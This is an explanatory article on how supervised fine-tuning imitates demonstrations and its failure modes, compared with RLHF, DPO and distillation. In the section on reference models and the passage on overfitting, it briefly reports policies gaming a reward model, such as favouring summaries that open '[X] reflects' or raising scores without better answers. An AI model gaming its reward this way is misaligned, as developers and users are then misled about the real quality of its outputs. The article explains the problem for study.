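# Why supervised fine-tuning copies its data and overfits, and how preference optimisation differs

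## Demonstrations, comparisons and the ways to train on them

Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the web, books and code. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training needs some signal about what a good answer looks like. The obvious one is a collection of good answers, which the developer can train the model to produce.

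Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example answers. It comes first in nearly every published training recipe but is rarely the last step. Most developers then train the model on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers. This second kind of training, called preference optimisation, makes answers of the preferred sort more likely. It usually costs more than SFT and fails in different ways. Whether it is worth using depends on what each kind of training rewards.

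### What a pretrained model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36.

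Pretraining is not designed to make a model useful. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), illustrates this with two versions of the same model. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B produces George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. The pretrained model could already produce the correct name, and post-training changed which continuation was likely.

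The model is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. All post-training shifts probability from some answers to others, and the methods differ in how they determine which answers should gain.

### Writing an answer and judging one

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an example answer for the model to reproduce. A comparison produces a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Labellers sometimes record how strongly they prefer one answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but training usually uses only which answer they preferred. "Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the other in its pair, and as Lambert points out, both can be wrong.

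The case for comparisons starts from the common experience that it is easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, while training GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to summarise novels passage by passage. A labeller needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two. Including reading time, a demonstration therefore took 6.5 minutes and a comparison took 4, a modest saving. When labellers made three comparisons for each passage they read, each comparison took 1.8 minutes in practice, less than a third of the time for a demonstration.

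A comparison is faster to make than a written summary, but it carries at most one bit of information (which of two options the labeller prefers), while a summary may carry thousands. Training on comparisons still beat pure imitation in the team's experiments, and the advantage was clearer when they measured labellers' time instead of the number of labels.

The time saved by using comparisons also depends on writing being the slow part. A labeller took more than 12 hours to read a whole book and only a little over one hour to write its summary, so replacing the writing with a comparison would have saved almost no time. Cutting the books into passages made comparisons quick.

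A few demonstrations can teach a model more than hundreds of preference pairs. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024), one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations in a personal style and labelled 500 preference pairs. The team compared training Mistral 7B on the pairs with training it on the demonstrations using its own method, DITTO, which treats each demonstration as preferable to the model's own attempts. Training on pairs sampled from the original model never produced the researcher's style. Pairs sampled from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations helped more, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO.

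One annotator is weak evidence, and DITTO is not plain imitation, but the explanation is plausible. A labeller can only choose among answers that some model has already produced. If none is close to the target, the label gives little information about where the target lies. A demonstration can show the model an answer it would almost never have generated.

By 2026, other models write most demonstrations. Lambert judges that synthetic answers have largely replaced human ones for SFT, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, while leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two open models, lists Kimi K3 as the source of its mathematics and science answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro for proofs and GLM-5.2 for competitive programming. A model trained this way learns to imitate stronger models,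 including any errors that survive the filtering.

### From data to a trained model

SFT takes the demonstrations and raises the probability of each example answer, token by token, with the same kind of objective as pretraining.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a separate reward model on preference pairs. This model scores individual answers, and the scores of two answers predict which one a labeller would prefer. The policy then generates its own answers to new prompts, so nobody has to supply ideal ones at this stage. The reward model scores these answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores.

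Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with OpenAI's InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts for demonstrations, 33,000 for comparisons and 31,000, without human labels, for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, about twelve times the 4.9 for SFT, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. These figures exclude the labellers' wages.

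Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs, without a reward model or repeated generation. It uses a classification loss that raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning can also run without preferences, with a verifiable reward, where an automatic check supplies the score. In one of the programming environments in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, for instance, software compiles the model's C++ program, runs it against tests and returns 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. The training loop is much like that of RLHF, but the tests don't measure the quality of prose. The distinction matters because much of the recent evidence about "reinforcement learning" comes from training with checks like this one and is not direct evidence about learning from preferences.

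### Measuring how far a model has moved

A policy can raise its score in ways nobody intended. Wu and colleagues found at one point that their model strongly favoured summaries beginning "[X] reflects". They therefore started each new round of reinforcement learning from the latest supervised model and penalised the policy for drifting away from it. A frozen starting model used in this way is a reference model, and the usual measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

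$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For each outcome, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's probability under $P$. The first distribution therefore determines how much each outcome counts, and swapping the two distributions changes the result.

Suppose the demonstrations for some prompt split evenly between answer A and answer B, while the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B only 0.01. With the data first, the divergence is

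$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61.$$

With the model first, it is

$$0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64.$$

The data-first divergence is large because half its weight falls on B, which the model now rarely produces. The model-first calculation gives B a weight of only one per cent, so the near-loss of B has little effect on the result. If the model never produced B, the data-first divergence would be infinite, while the model-first divergence would reach only 0.69.

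If the data instead contain A 99 per cent of the time and the model splits evenly, the two figures swap. The model-first direction now gives the larger figure, because the model often generates an answer that the data rarely contain.

SFT minimises the KL divergence with the data distribution first, often called forward KL. This pushes the model to keep some probability on everything in the demonstrations, including bad answers. The penalty in RLHF puts the policy first and the reference model second, which is reverse KL. This penalty can stay fairly small when the policy drops many of the reference model's answers, but it grows large when the policy puts probability on answers that are very unlikely under the reference model.

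### The model's own answers and other people's

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained. Demonstrations by people or other models are off-policy. In their survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say the main difference between the two methods is that SFT learns from prepared answers and reinforcement learning from the model's own generations. DPO can use on-policy or off-policy preference pairs.

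The term "on-policy" is used more loosely for preference data, where it often means only that the answers came from a recent version of the same model. InstructGPT's comparisons mostly used answers from the supervised models, with some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning.

Prompts or tasks that differ in kind from the training data are out-of-distribution. A model can encounter them even when its users stay the same. The book summariser first summarised passages, then summarised its own summaries. Wu and colleagues noted that each round of training changed those summaries, so the later steps always began with text unlike anything in training.

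A model overfits when it improves on its training data but gets worse on new cases, or on the quality the developer cares about. A model fine-tuned for too long on a few thousand demonstrations can assign them ever higher probability while its answers to new prompts get worse. Preference optimisation can also overfit, raising the reward model's score without improving the answers.

### The usual order, and whether developers still follow it

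The textbook order is pretraining, SFT, preference optimisation and then, since late 2024, often reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. SFT comes early because comparing a model's answers is of little use when it does not yet answer questions. Tülu 3 followed this order with roughly a million demonstrations, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts with checkable answers. *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, still describes SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients, with DPO after SFT.

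In their 2026 reports, large developers use most of the same methods but arrange them differently. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that ends with RLHF, after training on verifiable rewards and a separate stage for software engineering. Its successor, Nemotron 3.5 Super, trains on verifiable rewards and RLHF together, with each answer scored by whichever checker or reward model fits the task. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the smaller model in the same report, has lighter training, with SFT and verifiable rewards.

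The larger change is a new final stage, on-policy distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) both describe training a set of specialist models and then using this method to merge their skills into one student. The student generates an answer, a specialist teacher assigns a probability to each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This is imitation, as in SFT, but on the student's own text, as in reinforcement learning. Nemotron 3.5 Super uses reverse KL for this distillation.

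One of its teachers, an "alignment teacher" trained mainly by RLHF, supplies the signal for 20 per cent of the prompts in the first round of distillation and 30 per cent in the second. So part of what the final model learns about preferences comes from copying a model already trained with preference optimisation.

Running SFT before reinforcement learning is the part of the old order that has held up best. The well-known exception is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which skipped SFT and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the model checked its own work but its outputs were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek brought demonstrations back for the full R1 model.

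Much less information is available about the most widely used models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the training text. OpenAI states in its system card for GPT-5.5 that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. Neither statement gives the order of the stages or the amount of data in each.

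### Whose preferences

The human preferences used to train InstructGPT came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired after a screening test and gave instructions to follow. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with any broader notion of human values. Labellers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original group. The preference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of the first team, but it could still reflect a taste common to people who do this kind of work.

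The judge is increasingly a model. For tasks without an automatic check, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against written criteria. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to judge and to answer at the same time. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this needs only a minimal set of human annotations, so a "preferred" answer in this setup is largely one that the model itself rates higher. According to Lambert, it is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind other leading models comes from people.

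## What supervised fine-tuning optimises and what it leaves out

SFT turns each demonstration into a series of prediction tasks. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates this with the question "What is the color of the sky?" and a demonstrated answer that begins "The color of the sky". The model receives the question and has to predict "The". It then receives the question followed by "The" and has to predict "color", and so on to the end. Even if the model predicts badly, the next task still starts from the demonstrated text, a practice called teacher forcing.

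For a prompt $x$ and a demonstrated answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\theta$ is the set of parameters that training adjusts, and $y_{<t}$ are the demonstrated tokens before position $t$. A three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a loss of 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02. The amount a token adds to the loss grows as its probability falls, from nothing at a probability of 1 to a great deal near zero.

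### What the loss rewards

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities first, so the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole answer. Training minimises its average over the demonstrations. If the demonstrations come from a distribution $P$, that average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\big[-\ln \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

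The first part, $H(P)$, is the entropy of the data, which measures how much the demonstrations vary. Training cannot change it, so training can lower the average loss only by lowering the KL divergence from the data to the policy, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If SFT succeeded perfectly, the policy would therefore give the same answers as the demonstrators, in the same proportions.

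The formula contains no measure of answer quality, which affects training only through the choice of demonstrations. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts, using summaries written by the posters. They identified three problems with supervised fine-tuning. The loss doesn't distinguish important errors from trivial ones. It rewards putting probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. And the contexts in training differ from those in use, where the model continues its own text. They gave these as reasons to train on human preferences instead, and their labellers preferred the resulting summaries to those from the supervised models.

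If a policy matched the data exactly, the only problem would be the poor demonstrations, because the policy would make no errors that the demonstrators didn't make and its own text would look like theirs. Real policies don't match the data exactly, so all three gaps matter in practice.

### Errors that cost the same

Suppose a demonstration reads "The company dismissed forty workers", and the policy gives the token "dismissed" a probability of 0.6. That position adds $-\ln 0.6 = 0.51$ to the loss. The loss is the same whether the other 0.4 is on "sacked", which would keep the meaning, or on "hired", which would make the sentence false, because the formula contains only the probability of the demonstrated token.

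On its own, this example overstates the problem. Other people who describe layoffs will write "sacked", and hardly anyone will write "hired", so over a large dataset a policy that favours "hired" has a higher loss than one that favours "sacked". But this difference in loss reflects how often people use each word. A model that imitated the data perfectly would give an unusual synonym and a false word the same probability if they were equally rare in the data, however harmful the false word was.

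The same property affects what a model learns when it can't learn everything, because slightly better predictions of many ordinary words can lower the loss more than a much better prediction of one fact. In an answer of 50 tokens, 49 might be ordinary wording and one a date. Raising the probability of every wording token from 0.50 to 0.52 lowers the loss by 1.92, while raising the probability of the correct date from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers it by only 1.50.

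### Poor demonstrations get probability too

A developer might collect many demonstrations for one prompt, of which half give answer A, which is accurate and concise, 30 per cent give answer B, which is accurate but padded, and 20 per cent give answer C, which contains an invented fact. After perfect SFT, the model would return the three answers in the same proportions, so one user in five would get the invented fact.

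A larger model wouldn't help, and neither would more demonstrations from the same source. The lowest possible average loss here is 1.03, the entropy of the data. A policy that gave A 80 per cent of the time, B 15 per cent and C 5 per cent would be better for readers, but its average loss would be 1.28. Training from that policy would raise the probability of the invented fact from 5 per cent towards 20. A policy that never produced C would have an infinite loss.

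Even someone summarising his own post can produce a flawed demonstration. In one post that Stiennon and colleagues print, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first ever date. He says he is nervous, excited and "a bit scared". His own summary, which served as the reference, describes him as "terrified" and leaves out that he has never been on a date before. Labellers gave the top overall mark to 23 per cent of the human-written summaries and 20 per cent of those from the team's supervised model with 6.7 billion parameters, about what one would expect if the model copied its data faithfully.

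The developer could delete the C answers, and SFT would then return A and B with probabilities of 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. But somebody would first have to judge which answers are bad. Preference labels record such judgements, which the SFT loss itself does not use.

Another option is to keep the demonstrations and reverse the KL divergence, since the policy-first direction penalises dropping rare answers less. Sun suggests this kind of imitation for open-ended tasks. It requires knowing how likely the demonstrators would have been to give an answer the model generated, which can't be determined from a finite dataset. The usual workaround is to train a second model to distinguish demonstrations from generated answers and use its output as the training signal. Even then, the reverse divergence is zero only when the policy equals the data distribution. Reversing the divergence changes which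 answers a policy of limited capacity drops, but a policy that can match the data still ends at 50, 30 and 20.

Developers can also change how they sample answers without changing the policy itself. Sampling at a temperature $\tau$ below 1 raises each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If A, B and C were single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 would turn 50, 30 and 20 per cent into 65.8, 23.7 and 10.5. At 0.25 the invented fact would fall to 2.2 per cent, and near zero the policy would almost always give A. Stiennon and colleagues used a temperature of zero for all the models in their final human evaluations, because it worked better than the alternatives they tried.

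Low temperature helps here only because the best answer is also the most common one. If half the demonstrators had padded their answers, the model would produce padding every time. Low temperature can also fail when good answers vary more than bad ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the answers are accurate but spread evenly over ten wordings, and the remaining 20 per cent repeat one false claim word for word. Each accurate wording then has a probability of 8 per cent, and the false claim is the most likely answer. Stiennon and colleagues note that beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations to find a likely complete answer, often improves quality but can lead to repetition.

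### When an imitator beats its demonstrators

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed that a plain imitator can't outperform its best teacher, but that it can when the temperature is low. In their setting, an expert chosen at random answers each prompt, and the learner has unlimited data. A plain imitator then learns the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't exceed the best expert's score.

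Low-temperature sampling, however, works like a majority vote among the experts, so it can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose there are two experts and two equally common kinds of question, each with ten possible answers. Each expert is always right on one kind and guesses at random on the other, so each scores 55 per cent. A policy that imitates both also scores 55 per cent, because on every question it gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 and each wrong answer 0.05. Since the right answer is always the most likely, the policy scores 100 per cent at a temperature near zero.

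Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess. They trained 50-million-parameter models on text records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. One model's data came only from players rated up to 1000, another's from players up to 1300 and a third's from players up to 1500. With the temperature near zero, the first two models played at around 1500. The third model did not surpass the players it was trained on.

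The team's explanation is that weak players make different blunders, so each blunder gets little probability when averaged over many players, and low temperature removes it. In games by the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by much more in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one model failed to improve because, while a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. The moves in that model's training data were indeed less varied than those in the other two datasets.

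For a low temperature to remove errors from a language model's answers, the demonstrators' mistakes must differ. If most of them believe the same myth, a low temperature makes the model repeat it every time instead of most of the time. The Reddit imitator, which also answered at temperature zero, did slightly worse than the people it imitated. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

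In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this "skill denoising" as one of three ways an imitator can surpass its sources, along with "skill selection" and "skill generalization". In their experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped. So the mix of demonstrations matters as well as their average quality, and an imitator can perform better than the simple averaging argument suggests.

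### The model's own text as context

During SFT, the model predicts each token from text that a demonstrator wrote, but in use, every token after the first follows text that the model itself wrote. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to demonstrated contexts. The concern is that a small mistake leads to an unfamiliar context, where another mistake is more likely, so mistakes compound.

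The idea is older than modern language models, and its standard illustration is driving. A careful driver rarely drifts towards the edge of the road, so recordings of careful driving contain few examples of how to steer back. A system trained on them may drift slightly and then have little to imitate.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates and builds on Ross and Bagnell's bound on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert in situations that the expert reaches, and let $T$ be the number of steps. If the penalty at each step is at most 1, the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. The bound grows with $T^2$ because a departure can happen at any of the $T$ steps, and in the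 worst case the learner then gets all the remaining steps wrong.

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is $100^2\times 0.001 = 10$ mistakes. If one mistake didn't lead to others, the expected number would be 0.1. Over 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, or a mistake at every step.

These figures are upper limits, but Ross and colleagues cite an example that comes within about a factor of two of the limit. In that example, each output depends on the one before, so one error makes all later outputs wrong until a second error happens to cancel it. Their exact formula gives an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps. About 90 per cent of runs would contain no mistakes, and the rest would average about 50.

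Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The algorithm first trains the learner to imitate the expert. The learner then acts on its own, and the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken there. The algorithm adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the learner on everything collected so far and repeats the process. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the learner's own mistakes produce, along with the right response to each. The team used DAgger to train learners to play Super Mario Bros. and to drive in a 3D racing game.

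If the learner's error rate is $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, the bound on the extra cost falls to $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong step can add to that cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With $u=1$, the running figures give a bound of 0.1 mistakes instead of 10. The improvement depends on the expert being able to recover, as a driver can after drifting onto the verge. If one wrong step ruins everything after it, as when the car falls into a ravine, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the advantage disappears.

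Applied to text, DAgger would need someone to supply the right next token after each of the model's own unfinished answers. An ordinary SFT dataset has no such labels, though distillation on the model's own samples gets them from a teacher model.

### When the growth with length disappears

The quadratic bound takes the error rate as given. But the error rate depends on the loss and the data, and a longer demonstration contains more data. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how far an imitator falls short of its expert after training on $n$ demonstrations with the same logarithmic loss as SFT. For an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

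$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; 8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the difference in expected total reward between the expert $\pi^*$ and the imitator $\hat\pi$. $R$ is the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could produce. The length of the answer does not appear in the formula.

The proof uses the fact that the imitator and the expert produce the same text until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether one follows the expert's path or the imitator's. The logarithmic loss concerns the probability of whole answers, so minimising it limits the chance of any disagreement, after which the imitator can lose at most $R$.

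With the earlier error rate of 0.001, the chance of at least one departure in 100 steps is about 10 per cent. If a reader gives the whole answer a single score between 0 and 1, $R$ is 1 and the imitator loses at most about 0.1 on average. The earlier figure of 10 mistakes comes from scoring every step separately, which makes $R$ equal to 100. A single score is the more natural choice for a chatbot.

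Foster and colleagues' result requires three conditions. The total reward must have a limit that doesn't grow with length, the model must use the same parameters at every position, and it must be able to represent the expert's policy. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, share their parameters across positions. It is much less certain that a given model can represent its demonstrators' policy.

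Human demonstrators also vary, which weakens the guarantee. The gap then shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many instead of twice as many. If each answer gets a single score, the gap still doesn't grow with the answer's length. But if every step earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the length, and corrections from the expert don't remove this problem in general.

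In experiments by Foster and colleagues, models trained to imitate a simulated walker and an Atari player did no worse as the task got longer. But in the experiment most like writing text, where the model had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, it fell further behind its expert as the sequences grew. The researchers attribute this to the expert, because longer bracket sequences take a more complex network to represent.

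Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, showed that error can again grow with answer length when the model can't represent the data distribution. Error here is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are. Even if some available policy is within $\epsilon^2$ of the data, training on the logarithmic loss can select one whose error is proportional to $\epsilon^2$ times the length of the answer. No training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid this in general. Other procedures can in principle, but they showed that for a simplified class of models, no efficient algorithm comes close to avoiding it, under a standard assumption from cryptography.

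One example of this mismatch, from Rohatgi and colleagues, is training a weak student on a powerful teacher's output. Teacher output is now a common source of SFT data, so the reassuring theorem may not cover many of the cases where developers would like to rely on it.

### Whether text behaves like driving

A popular, stronger version of the compounding argument, associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, holds that models which write one token at a time are bound to fail on long tasks. If each step is right with probability $p$, all $T$ steps are right with probability $p^T$. At 99 per cent accuracy, the chance of a perfect run falls to one half after 69 steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) points out that this calculation assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. The same calculation also shows how much better accuracy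 helps, since at 99.9 per cent the chance of a perfect run doesn't fall to one half until 693 steps.

Errors matter less in ordinary prose than in this calculation, because there are many acceptable ways to continue a paragraph and an odd word in one sentence rarely ruins the next. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured how much worse a model writes when it continues its own text instead of real text. They trained a small transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages from either a real article or the model. Real passages improved the automatic quality scores by only about 1 per cent, and the advantage did not grow as the passages got longer. On a scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave continuations of 60-token real passages 3.61 for quality, against 3.59 for continuations of the model's own.

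When He et al. shuffled the words of the preceding passage, the model's continuation got worse, but the effect faded as the model kept writing. They concluded that researchers might have overestimated exposure bias.

However, their test mostly measures fluency and overlap with real text, so a false passage can still score well. The passages were also short by today's standards. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, finding that errors do accumulate and lead to poor text. They also explain that perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit, misses this accumulation because it is calculated from predictions on human-written text. It therefore doesn't measure how the model continues its own mistakes.

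Sinha and colleagues used a task in which every error is easy to identify. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, yet even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models in this test, completed fewer than half of its runs correctly by the fifteenth turn. The team then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were much more accurate when a long history was correct, but errors in the history still reduced their accuracy.

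This is close to the effect that the driving analogy predicts, except that Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier total in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue a pattern, or that the models may have worked out each new turn without looking back at their previous answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first, which favours the second explanation. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that reinforcement learning cures exposure bias. It also doesn't isolate SFT as the cause, because it tested finished models and did not vary how they were trained.

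Some of what looks like compounding error is also accurate imitation. In the example with answers A, B and C, the demonstrations that contain the invented fact carry on as if it were true, so the loss trains a policy that has just written that fact to elaborate on it. Polished data rarely includes demonstrations that make a mistake and then withdraw it, so SFT provides little practice in withdrawing mistakes. According to Sinha and colleagues, Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy for exposure bias in 2015, because a model that trains on its own output can learn to correct its mistakes.

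## What models copy from their demonstrations

The demonstrations in a dataset may all share a layout and tone, while a given fact may appear in only one. A model that learns to imitate them is therefore trained far more on the layout and tone than on any single fact.

### Style without substance

In early 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on nearly 90,000 public examples of ChatGPT's output, most of them dialogues that users had posted on the website ShareGPT. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 per cent of the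 best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

However, imitation training did not improve scores on tests with fixed answers. On Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, it lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 17 to 10 and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31. Scores for general knowledge and programming did not rise. Adding more imitation data made little difference, but starting from a larger pretrained model helped a lot.

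The models had learned ChatGPT's style very well. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time before imitation training and 81 per cent after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. A second answer from ChatGPT itself was also a list only 83 per cent of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 per cent. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but the content was wrong throughout, which crowd workers without expertise could easily miss.

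The models could have scored lower without losing knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the decline to a tension between conversational training data and the tests, and Natural Questions is scored by exact match, so a correct but chatty answer can be marked wrong. In a second experiment, they had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test. Training on these raised the two models' scores to 22 and 27. Since 6,000 examples can contain few of the facts in the test, much of the gain probably came from learning to give short answers using facts LLaMA had already learned.

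### How far a thousand examples go

In the same month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, drew a much more optimistic conclusion from a similar premise. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a few good demonstrations should be enough. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 demonstrations. Of these, 750 came from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

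Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. LIMA also beat the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding more examples of the same kind did little.

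The two studies mostly agree. Both concluded that knowledge comes from pretraining, and LIMA began with a model five times the size of Gudibande and colleagues' largest. But LIMA's main evidence is crowd workers' judgements, and in the other study crowd workers' judgements had missed the ChatGPT imitators' errors. LIMA shows that a thousand examples can teach a strong model to write answers people like. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, and weaker still about behaviour that few of the demonstrations covered. Only 13 training prompts involved toxic or malicious requests, and LIMA gave safe answers to 6 of 10 test prompts with malicious intent.

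Later work has complicated the hypothesis more than refuted it. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that the early studies showed superficial methods working to some degree but didn't measure how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" as vague. Supporters have also made separate claims, some arguing that a model needs few examples, others that few parameters have to change, and others that a good prompt can do a lot without any training.

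The choice of examples affects more than format. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a Google model, PaLM 2-S, on short factual questions. Training only on facts the model always recalled gave 40.5 per cent accuracy on new questions. Training on facts it recalled only some of the time gave 43.6 per cent, and nearly all the improvement was on other facts of this kind. The format was the same in both cases, so the demonstrations must have changed how well the model used its existing knowledge.

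### Facts the model does not have

Even a correct demonstration can teach a model to guess, as John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk summarised by the news site The Decoder. Suppose a dataset asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer, "Solo". If the model learned about the film in pretraining, the example trains it to answer from memory. If it didn't, the example trains it to guess. Over many such examples, the model learns to give a plausible answer whether or not it knows the correct one.

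Checking the dataset for errors won't help, because the demonstrated answer is true whether or not the model being trained has learned it. The person writing the demonstration usually can't tell whether it has. Schulman expected this problem to be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's output, since ChatGPT has learned many things that they haven't. Conversely, a demonstration that answers "I don't know" to a question whose answer the model has learned trains it to withhold information.

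Goldberg (2023) develops this argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. A model trained on an answer it had no way of knowing may simply memorise it, which does little harm. But developers fine-tune in the hope that the model will generalise, and the only behaviour it can generalise from such an answer is making things up. One reader objected that in the InstructGPT experiments the supervised models made things up less often than either the pretrained model or the RLHF models. However, those experiments measured this on tasks where the answer should come from a text in the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about recall from memory.

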